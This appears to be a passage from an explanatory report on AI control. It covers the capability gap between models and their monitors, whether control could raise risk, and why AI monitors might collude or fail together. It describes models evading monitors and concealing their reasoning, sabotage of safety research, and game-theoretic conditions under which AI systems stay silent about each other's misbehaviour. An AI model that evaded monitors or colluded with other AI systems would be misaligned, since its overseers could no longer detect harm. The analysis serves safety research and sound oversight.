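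No real system has a rating like this. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a similar gap between what AI systems can do and how well developers, governments and other institutions can understand, restrain and interrupt them. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure. They also point out that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control has failed, since safeguards may have had margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. The gap that matters most for control is more specific than one in general ability. It is between a system's skill at hiding harm and a monitor's skill at recognising it, and recognising a trick is often easier than inventing one.

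### How fast could the gap open?

If monitors improve as fast as the systems they watch, the gap between them need not grow. Suppose that AI systems gain 200 points a year and that a developer needs a year to become confident enough in a model to use it as a monitor. The monitor is then always 200 points behind. It catches 24 per cent of harmful acts and has a 94 per cent chance of catching at least one in ten attempts. Control could last for many years under these conditions. Accelerating progress would threaten it, because a year-old monitor would be further behind the system it watches.

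METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, found signs that Anthropic's AI research was accelerating. The evaluator's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration, and thought that AI systems' contribution to the research probably explained most of it.

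Putting METR's range into the illustrative model shows how such an acceleration could affect control. Only the first column uses METR's figures, and the rest follows from the invented starting point of 200 points a year.

| Speed of progress compared with the earlier rate | Gap if monitors are a year behind | Chance of catching one act | Chance of catching at least one of ten | Delay that would keep the gap at 200 points |
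|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 24% | 94% | 12 months |
| 1.3 | 260 | 18% | 87% | 9 months |
| 2 | 400 | 9% | 61% | 6 months |
| 3 | 600 | 3% | 27% | 4 months |

A developer that doubles its rate of progress must therefore approve new monitors in half the time to maintain the same level of protection. That may be difficult, because some evidence about a model accumulates only as people use it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. At that rate, a year-old monitor could be several generations behind.

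#### Reasons to doubt a runaway

In September, Anthropic reported a more reassuring finding in its system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5. It found no sustained doubling of research speed. But it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi, and that is within METR's range. METR also had later data and could include unreleased models. The two findings are compatible, since a company that has only recently doubled its speed has not yet sustained it.

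AI assistance also seems to speed up individual employees more than it speeds up model development. Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports, but measured progress only doubled. The staff may be overestimating, and METR calls such answers hard to interpret. Or they may be much faster at tasks that were never the main obstacle. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

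METR's results also support the argument that control can gain useful time. Most of the acceleration METR found came from AI systems assisting people, and little from systems working alone, so systems that people still direct can evidently speed up research a great deal. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. Safety research often lacks a clear specification, so it may not speed up as much.

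#### Whether faster research leads to faster research still

Rendall and colleagues describe the worry as a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are better still at building the next ones. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder, so one doubling of speed need not lead to another.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that their ability A grows with total past research R according to A ∝ R^r, and that new research proceeds at a speed proportional to A. Each doubling of R then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months when r is 1.2 and about three and a half years when r is 0.8. A fairly small difference in r, which nobody knows well, therefore determines whether doublings get faster or slower. Research also needs people and computing power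 for experiments, and a shortage of either would slow it in both cases.

METR looked for such limits and saw no evidence of significant ones over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

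Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, expects the loop to matter soon. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he predicts much faster gains in capability within a year or two. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks they should probably slow down now, which in the illustrative model would give monitors time to catch up.

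By contrast, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. If METR's central estimate is right, control may be useful for a shorter period than Greenblatt, one of its main proponents, assumed. Developers may also find it hard to tell how much of that period remains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

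### Do safeguards or weak models keep the risk low?

The risk of catastrophe can be low because the safeguards are strong or because the model is too weak to need them, but only strong safeguards offer any protection as models improve.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues both that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that is already known or that appears only in certain contexts. The report gives less assurance about a model with pervasive, undiscovered misalignment, the case for which control matters most. It considers such a model very unlikely, but rates catastrophic harm from one as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of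 the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from Anthropic's report alone, so they could judge the reasoning but not test the safeguards.

METR's reviews of a different danger, that a model might automate research, show how briefly a model's lack of capability can serve as a safeguard. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because later evidence indicated that the model was incapable of such research in key domains. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. By November, METR still accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

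Models currently write out much of their reasoning before they act, which gives monitors a large advantage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The trend seems to have continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI found even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

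OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of internal coding tasks. Better alignment could compensate for weaker monitoring. If a model is half as likely to attempt harm, but control stops 60 per cent of otherwise successful attempts instead of 80, the expected loss stays the same. However, a model that is harder to monitor might receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so the improvement is probably at least partly real.

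A developer can also give up the monitors' advantage through its choice of design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped transformers alarmed several safety experts, who feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until models' reasoning became completely opaque. The design did not necessarily make Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. But if a later design did hide a system's reasoning, the gap between the system and its monitors would widen immediately, even if the system were no more capable than the one it replaced.

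Some unreleased models may already be hard to monitor. According to Business Standard, Axios reported in November that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether they could reliably monitor their most advanced internal systems. Axios's sources said some of those systems had shown signs of concealing their reasoning. These are second-hand accounts from unnamed people, and the same article notes that no AI system has yet improved itself without human help.

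Developers have to retest their safeguards on each new model to know how strong they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Developers therefore have to rebuild the tests too, and a company that finishes a new model every month or two has little time to do it.

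## Could control make a catastrophe more likely?

Control could make a catastrophe more likely if it led cautious developers to use systems they would otherwise have avoided, or if it hid early signs of danger from the public. Whether it does depends mostly on what would happen without it. If developers would have used a system anyway, adding a safeguard usually helps.

### Does delay make the failure worse?

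If control eventually fails against systems far more capable than their monitors, it may only postpone a disaster until those systems are more powerful. *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) compares safety measures to chalk for a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk so she can climb higher. Without it she will break a few bones, but with it she will fall from a height that could kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

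Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we should not adopt safety measures. "Failure" here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument is meant as a puzzle, and anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to decide which premise to give up. It applies to alignment as well as control, but it seems to fit control especially well because control leaves a system's aims unchanged.

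Control's defenders mainly reject the first premise. Failure is close to certain if the yearly risk stays constant. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure within 50 years is 92 per cent. But if the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 10 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk can fall so fast. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. Getting closer to perfect safety takes increasing precision, which doing damage doesn't require. Even if AI improved safeguards as quickly as it became more dangerous, the balance between the two would fluctuate, and a brief lapse would do more damage the later it came.

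These are good reasons to doubt that control alone could last for decades. They are weaker objections to Greenblatt and Shlegeris's proposal to rely on control for a limited period while the controlled systems do safety research.

#### What the extra time has to achieve

Suppose that a failure now would do 10 units of damage and a failure in three years would do 100. Control prevents the early failure, and developers have a probability a of making their systems reliably safe before the later one. The expected damage with control is then (1 − a) × 100, which is less than the 10 units from an early failure only if a is more than 90 per cent. If damage rises this steeply, denying that the later failure is certain isn't enough to defeat the argument.

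However, this comparison assumes that the early failure is also the last. A climber with broken bones stops climbing, but AI developers might carry on and suffer the later failure as well. If they do so with probability b, the expected loss without control is 10 + b × 100, and control is the better choice when

a + b > 0.9.

If an early disaster would cut the chance of the later one to 50 per cent, control is worth having as long as a is above 40 per cent. If the early disaster would change nothing, control is worth having even if nobody does anything useful with the time, because it still prevents the first disaster.

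Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack to succeed will be fifteen times as deadly, but saving it is still plainly right. They agree that it is, but reply that AI is different because the later disasters are not certain and an early one might make them less likely. This is fair, but it makes the argument depend on how much people learn from early disasters.

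They also make two concessions that support the case for control. First, if there is a limit to how bad a failure can be, their argument applies only up to that limit. Once a system could kill everyone, delaying the failure would mostly give people more years to live. They suspect there may be no limit, though, since an AI could do worse than kill us. Second, they accept that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, because handles make a fall less likely and also let a falling climber slow herself down. Containment is more like a handle than chalk, since it can limit the damage after other safeguards have failed.

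### The dangerous valley

A developer may decide whether to use an AI system based on how safe it seems. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to deploy but not safe enough for society to benefit. The paper is about alignment, but the same reasoning applies to control.

If three premises hold, a partial safeguard can lead to a harmful deployment that would not otherwise have happened. The premises are that a developer deploys a system when it expects to gain from doing so, that other people would bear most of the loss from a catastrophe, and that a partial safeguard can bring the risk below the level the developer will accept but not below the level society would accept.

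Suppose deploying a system is worth 10 units to its developer and 20 to society, including the developer. A catastrophe would cost society 1,000 units, of which the developer counts 100 as its own. The developer will deploy if the risk is below 10 per cent, but society benefits only if it is below 2 per cent. Without control, the risk is 15 per cent.

| Safeguards | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain from deploying | Society's expected gain from deploying |
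|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | −5 | −130 |
| Control that stops 60% of catastrophes | 6% | +4 | −40 |
| Control that stops 90% of catastrophes | 1.5% | +8.5 | +5 |

Without control, a self-interested developer does not deploy the system, and nobody loses anything. With either form of control, the developer deploys it. Society then loses 40 units on average under the weaker form and gains 5 under the stronger one.

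But developers don't always make this calculation, or make it correctly. A developer that feared a rival or underestimated the danger might deploy the system without any control, at an expected loss to society of 130 units. The weaker form of control would then reduce that loss by 90 units. Even the weaker form is worth having on average if the chance that the developer would have deployed without control is more than about 31 per cent.

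The valley may be a bigger problem for control than for alignment, because control is meant to make it acceptable to use a system whose aims are in doubt. In an online discussion of control, one commenter read a statement by OpenAI as reserving the right to keep using models internally even after finding that they were scheming, as long as control measures were in place. OpenAI's wording was less explicit. But the valley can begin before public release, since Guest and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous during training.

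A developer can also enter the valley by mistake. Suppose it believes that its control stops 90 per cent of catastrophes when it stops only 60. Even if the developer cared equally about everyone, it would deploy the system, expecting society to gain 5 units when it would lose 40. Guest and colleagues call this error a "false sense of security". They recommend having outside auditors assess risky systems and keeping a way to withdraw a system if the first assessment proves wrong.

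Their main remedy for the valley is to stop developers from deciding alone whether to deploy. In the example, a regulator that could refuse a licence would block the system until its risk fell below 2 per cent. They also suggest a "windfall clause", under which a developer would share profits above some very high level. This would reduce the private gain that makes a risky deployment attractive. They think measures like these could keep safety work very beneficial overall.

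### Spending safety on more capable systems

A developer can also respond to better safeguards by building a more dangerous system. Economists call this risk compensation, and the standard example is a driver who goes faster after fitting better brakes. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to competing AI developers, who can choose a more capable system or a safer one.

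Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains the model with a puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, but several years later the systems in use are as risky as before. The method makes systems safer at each level of performance, but the companies respond by raising performance to beat their rivals.

Safety improvements can raise the total risk in this model, but Modeling Cooperation considers that "highly unlikely" in practice. The increase requires an improvement that works equally well at every level of performance, and a particular mathematical rule for who wins the competition. Competition is more likely to cancel some or all of the benefit. But companies that are already building the most capable systems they can cannot respond to a safety improvement by increasing performance further, so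 the benefit remains. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety.

#### Why one developer might do the same

Competition makes risk compensation worse, but a developer with no rivals might do it too. *Notes on risk compensation* sets out a simple model in which a developer chooses a level of capability C after other people have done an amount S of safety work. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), and the outcome is then worth C + k to the developer, where k is how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe. The developer therefore maximises

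e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

The best choice is C = S − k if S is greater than k, and no system otherwise. If k is positive, as it presumably is for most people, more safety work makes survival less likely once S exceeds k. The table shows results for k = 1, along with a version in which capability beyond 3 has no further use.

| Safety work, S | Capability chosen with no upper limit | Chance of survival with no upper limit | Chance of survival if capability stops at 3 |
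|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

The first safety work does harm because the developer then builds a system it would otherwise have avoided. If capability has a limit, further safety work eventually makes everyone safer again. Aviation probably followed this pattern. Few people would fly if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the earliest ones did, so the first improvements led to more flights and more deaths. Later improvements made flying very safe.

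The model leaves out almost everything except risk compensation, and its author doesn't claim to know how large the effect is for AI. A commenter objected that the effect matters only if developers are showing "meaningful restraint", since a developer already going as fast as it can can't speed up. The author agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but expected more as systems became more valuable and more dangerous.

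There was more restraint in 2026, when OpenAI paused training and shelved a model, so better control could erode some of it. OpenAI resumed training in October after strengthening its safeguards. From outside, risk compensation would look like this, but so would a responsible developer's decision if the safeguards reduced the risk as much as OpenAI thought.

Control may lead to less risk compensation than other safety work. *Notes on risk compensation* favours improvements that make less capable systems safer without doing as much for more capable ones, because they give a developer less reason to move to the more capable systems. Control tends to fit this description, since it weakens as the capability gap grows. A developer that understood this would use control on its present systems and still fear the next ones, but one that didn't might assume that safeguards which had worked so far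 would keep working.

### Would control hide the warnings?

Small accidents can also prompt people to prevent larger ones. *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, an online essay, turns this into an argument against control, although its author calls it "mostly a guess". It runs roughly as follows:

1. Most attempts that control would stop would have failed anyway, because governments and other institutions are hard to overthrow.
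2. A failed attempt out in the world does visible damage, which can prompt serious action.
3. An attempt that a company stops internally prompts little action, because the company has every reason to play it down.
4. Control is less able to stop the attempts that could succeed.

Control would therefore remove useful warnings without preventing the catastrophes. The essay compares control to a dam that stops the floods expected every ten years but not those expected every fifty. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

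The fourth premise is plausible, because a monitor is likely to miss harmful acts far more often when the system it watches is more capable than it is. Control would therefore prevent most clumsy attempts but few skilful ones.

The first two premises are weaker. In the discussion below the essay, a defender of control replied that most sensible ways for an AI system to seek power would do no visible damage until it was too late. For example, a system that quietly sabotaged its developer's safety research would give the public no warning. Without control, the company might never find out either, so the alternative to detecting an attempt internally is often not detecting it at all.

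The defender also pointed out that the essay's reasoning seems to favour publishing the parameters of dangerous models, so that they cause trouble early. Another commenter objected to letting people suffer a medium-sized disaster for the sake of its lessons. The essay's author denied wanting anyone to create accidents deliberately. But a developer that left out a safeguard so that an accident could serve as a warning would still be risking other people's lives.

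Both sides thought evidence matters but disagreed about who has to see it. The essay's author pointed to aviation, where governments often acted only after people died, even when engineers already knew about the fault. The author also cited Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in public. Guest and colleagues similarly suggest that Microsoft's failure to fix Sydney before release may have been good for the world, because it made more people aware of misalignment without doing much harm. The defender of control doubted that Sydney had done much to motivate a response.

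People might draw the wrong lesson from even a clear disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a superintelligence able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake first. Any disaster that left people able to respond would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People might then fix the fault in that system and assume they had dealt with the problem.

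#### The response to the incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a fairly good test of the second premise, because it did real damage outside the company responsible and killed nobody. Branch (2026) wrote in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that OpenAI chose not to enable safeguards meant to contain the agents. If so, better control might have prevented the incident and everything that followed from it.

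After the Hugging Face breach, dozens of public interest groups and academics asked Congress to investigate, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Two members of the House, one from each party, cited the incident when they introduced a bill to make developers build "kill switches" into their models. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI and called its leaders' decisions "reckless", according to Kapko (2026) in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Later that month, a legal group sued the company, seeking an order barring its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission.

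AI executives also changed their tone. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes an earlier statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to coordinate on the pace of AI progress. The incidents may have influenced him, but AI systems had also become much more capable, which could have changed his mind without them.

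Binding rules were harder to obtain. A Senate hearing on 30 September ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Hawley wanted developers to pay for any damage their systems cause, while the White House preferred a voluntary pledge that another senator dismissed as unenforceable. Senators were also split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The break-in therefore shows that a visible accident can get legislators' attention within weeks, but not that it leads them to act effectively.

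There is also some evidence against the third premise. The essay's author doubted that a company would take strong action after catching its own model misbehaving, but OpenAI paused training in September after an incident that was apparently much less serious than the July break-in. However, OpenAI was already under investigation by then, and it might have reacted less strongly if the break-in had never happened.

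#### Making detected attempts count as warnings

Whether control deprives the public of warnings depends largely on how many detected attempts developers disclose. Suppose an accident has a 30 per cent chance of prompting effective action, a detected attempt has a 10 per cent chance if the public hears about it, and control catches five attempts for each one that would have become an accident. If the developer discloses all five, the chance that at least one prompts action is 41 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the accident. If each attempt has only a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, the figure falls to about 5 per cent.

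The numbers are invented, but based on them, the best answer to the essay seems to be requiring disclosure rather than doing without control. Chris Painter, METR's president, asked for something similar at the September hearing, where he told senators that he wanted companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents and how well safeguards work. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* proposes mandatory reports like those in aviation, with enough evidence for independent investigators to reconstruct what a system did and which safeguards failed.

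Monitoring would supply much of that evidence, since investigators can't reconstruct what agents did if nobody kept a record. A developer without control would have less to hide, but only because it would notice fewer attempts.

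## Why might AI systems collude or fail together?

AI systems might collude because they could gain more by helping one another than by obeying the people who oversee them. Developers also train AI systems on similar data in similar ways, so the systems might fail together without colluding. Either would weaken control, because developers rely on AI systems to check other AI systems.

Suppose a coding agent sabotages a program and none of the monitors reviewing its work raises an alarm. The monitors may have recognised the sabotage and kept quiet to help the agent, which is collusion. Or they may all have missed it because they share a gap in their knowledge. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason, and it requires no cooperation. The developer sees no alarm in either case, but rewarding monitors for reporting sabotage would help only if they had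 noticed it.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) uses the word only for agents that communicate, openly or implicitly. That definition is too narrow for AI control, because some of the most worrying arguments concern systems that cooperate without exchanging messages. A definition that required proof of intent would also be hard to apply, since it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI system in the traditional sense, as *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) points out.

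### Drexler's case that developers can prevent collusion

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that developers can readily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent systems that nobody trusts. He was answering people who thought such systems would inevitably collude.

Conspiracies are fragile when they need many members and one defector can ruin the plan. They are also harder to organise when members have different histories and opposing jobs, can't talk freely, and don't know the whole situation. Drexler argues that developers can create all these conditions, often for ordinary engineering reasons. They can ask several different models for answers and have others look for mistakes. They can also limit which systems exchange information, tell each one only what its task requires, and use fixed models that carry no memory from one problem to the next.

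If each of ten critics has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a flaw that the others would hide, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a single critic. The 11 per cent figure holds only if the critics decide independently, and Drexler's opponents doubt that they would.

In a later version of the argument, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler describes how an organisation could divide up a large project. Some models would compete to propose plans, and people would choose a plan with advice from other models. Specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, while separate systems checked their progress and reported to people. A system built for one narrow step might have little to gain from colluding.

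Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AI systems can resist collusion. Showing that two copies of one model might collude therefore doesn't refute him, but it should worry a developer that uses one copy to monitor the other.

### The case that capable systems would cooperate anyway

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. In his example, one system wants to make as many staples as possible, and another, which wants paperclips, checks its designs. Each would rather have half the universe than nothing, so the designer could promise the checker half in return for approving a dangerous design. The checker would have to verify the promise, perhaps by reasoning about the designer's code. People couldn't join the deal because they can't reason reliably about a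 superintelligence's code.

The essay *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* explains how misaligned AI systems might cooperate without any contact. It argues that better reasoners think more alike, because for any goal and situation there is a best way to decide what to do. A superintelligence could then predict what others would do by examining its own reasoning. If it concluded that it would join a conspiracy and share the gains fairly, it could expect the others to do the same. Similarly, two criminals who know each other well might give the police matching alibis without rehearsing them.

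The essay also argues that powerful parties negotiate with one another more often and more easily than with weak ones. A tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other will probably fail, because the powers can share information and offer each other more than the tribe can. Such attempts sometimes succeed, as when France helped the American colonies fight Britain. Developers also have an advantage over the tribe, because they decide whether their systems can communicate at all.

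Most of these arguments concern systems far more capable than people. Yudkowsky says that a human-level intelligence could not verify the kind of promise he describes. A weak trusted model would therefore be bad at colluding, which is a reason to use one even though it would miss some harm. A more capable monitor would be closer in capability to the system it monitors, but it may also be better at colluding.

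Copies of one model already reason alike, so the argument about similar reasoning could apply to them long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### When cooperation pays

Game theory gives a condition under which two self-interested systems could keep cooperating. Suppose that two AI systems repeatedly have the chance to hide each other's misbehaviour. In each round, each system either stays silent or reports the other. Three payoffs matter, measured in whatever the systems value:

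- T, the temptation, is what a system gets for reporting while the other stays silent.
- R, the reward, is what each gets if both stay silent.
- P, the punishment, is what each gets if both report.

T is greater than R, and R is greater than P. The discount factor, δ, is the value of a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It is lower if the systems are impatient or might never meet again.

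Assume that after one betrayal, both systems report each other in every later round. Permanent silence is then worth R/(1 − δ) to each system, while betrayal is worth T now plus P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Silence is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the threshold for the discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5. If the discount factor reflects only the chance of another round, the systems must expect to meet at least twice on average. Raising T, the payoff for defecting, to 9 increases the threshold to 6/8, or 0.75, and the systems must expect at least four meetings on average.

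A developer could get the same result by making silence less rewarding. If random audits cut R from 3 to 2 while T stayed at 5, the threshold would also be 0.75. Preventing future meetings would be even more effective, because with no next round, δ is zero and the condition can't hold. This is why Drexler favours systems that make single decisions with no memory of earlier ones.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two systems that expect betrayal will keep reporting each other however often they meet.

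#### Why copies may be different

The formula assumes that each system treats the other's choice as independent of its own. Perfect copies facing identical situations will make the same choice, so either both stay silent or both report. A copy that took this into account would stay silent whenever R is greater than P, even in a single round and no matter how large the temptation.

Less similar systems can be in between. Suppose two such systems meet only once, and one that stays silent gets nothing if the other reports it. With the original payoffs, silence is the better choice for a system that thinks the other is at least 71 per cent likely to choose as it does. Raising T to 9 raises this threshold only to 82 per cent. Philosophers dispute whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence about someone else's, but developers can't assume that an AI system will take the side they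 prefer.

### Lessons from competition law

Competition authorities give companies more reason to betray a cartel by offering leniency to the first one that confesses. That company can escape punishment, while the others are fined. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, give the example of a European truck cartel whose members were fined a total of 2.93 billion euros in 2016. MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel.

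The AI version would spare the first agent to report a conspiracy and treat later informers less leniently. Idowu and colleagues also describe a proposal to protect pricing algorithms from retaliation. If one algorithm cuts its price and the others punish it by cutting theirs, the scheme reimburses the first algorithm for its lost revenue. In the repeated game, this is like raising the informer's payoff after the betrayal. If that payoff rises from 1 to 2, the discount factor needed to sustain silence rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If it rises to 3, the informer loses nothing later by betraying the others, so informing is the better choice at any discount factor below 1.

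The comparison with cartels fails in several ways. One is that companies want money, which authorities can take away, while a misaligned AI system may want something that its developer can't identify or wouldn't provide. If the system expects a successful takeover to be worth 1,000 units, raising the reward for informing from 5 to 9 gives it no reason to inform. A takeover would also remove the people who had promised the reward.

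Punishment is also less reliable for AI systems than for companies. A company usually expects to exist next year, but developers can easily copy, reset or modify an AI system, so it isn't clear whether a penalty for one version should matter to the next.

Reports of collusion from AI systems may also be hard to verify. A company can hand over emails, but an agent might offer only a probability or data from its internal workings that nobody can interpret. An agent could also accuse an innocent system, or two agents could take turns colluding and informing to collect the rewards. Some agents may have nothing to confess, because training can lead them to act together in harmful ways without being aware of any agreement.

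Idowu and colleagues also list measures that don't depend on confessions. Auctioneers use sealed bids so that cartel members can't immediately see who has broken their agreement, and developers could have agents act without seeing one another's choices. Public agencies rotate staff so that regulators don't grow too close to the companies they oversee, and developers could keep changing which systems work together. These measures seem more dependable than rewards because a developer can use them without knowing its systems' goals. But they obstruct legitimate teamwork, and an agent that can't communicate freely may find it harder to report a conspiracy.

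### Failing together without colluding

If three independent monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful acts, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Now add a 5 per cent chance that some shared weakness makes all of them fail at once. The chance that nobody catches the act becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051,

or about 5.1 per cent, roughly 50 times as high. Seven more monitors of the same kind would lower it only to 5.0 per cent, while halving the chance of the shared failure would lower it to about 2.6 per cent.

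Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about alignment. They compared seven alignment techniques and concluded that the easily adopted ones share almost all the weaknesses they considered. They recommend giving priority to techniques that fail in different circumstances, often even over more reliable ones. The same advice applies to monitors. If their failures were unrelated, a monitor that misses 10 per cent of harmful acts and one that misses 30 per cent would together miss 3 per cent, fewer than the three similar monitors miss.

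#### Why separate development isn't enough

Monitors can fail together even if separate teams build them, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an older theory of software failures to AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it. For two monitors with average miss rates m₁ and m₂, the formula becomes

chance that both miss = m₁ × m₂ + covariance.

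The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one monitor tend to be hard for the other. Suppose that nine cases in ten are easy, and each monitor misses 1 per cent of them. The remaining cases are hard, and each monitor misses 91 per cent of those. Each monitor then misses 10 per cent of all cases, and both miss 8.3 per cent, even if neither affects the other. If their misses were independent across all cases, both would miss only 1 per cent. A misaligned system that could recognise the hard cases would get past both monitors more often, since both miss 83 per cent of those.

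Ghanem suggests measuring the problem by dividing the share of the reviewed system's flaws that a checker misses by the share it misses of flaws from elsewhere. If those shares are 20 and 10 per cent, the ratio is 2, and assuming independence would understate the risk by half. The ratio can also fall below 1 if the checker is strong where the other system is weak.

### Copies, related models and rivals

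How much two systems share affects both collusion and common-cause failure.

| Systems | What they share | Grounds for collusion | Risk of failing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Parameters, data and training | Probably similar aims, and nearly identical reasoning | Highest, since what deceives one will usually deceive the other |
| Different models from one developer | Much of the data and training, and sometimes a parent model | One flaw in training may give them similar aims | High, though an older model may have some different weaknesses |
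| Models from rival developers | Much public data, and sometimes a parent model | Weaker, though very capable systems might still bargain | Lower, but some blind spots remain |

Developers should usually count several copies of a model as one source of judgement, even if each has different instructions. Buying a monitor from a rival helps, but less than one might expect. Ghanem points out that two companies can have separate staff, managers and finances and still build on the same model or train on the same public data. The developer may also have to show the rival its confidential work, and may know little about how the rival trained the monitor.

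A check of a different kind can be more independent. For example, an ordinary program that blocks any payment above a fixed limit has no aims and doesn't share a language model's blind spots. But it catches only what its rules cover, and someone still has to decide whether the rules are right.

### Training agents to work together

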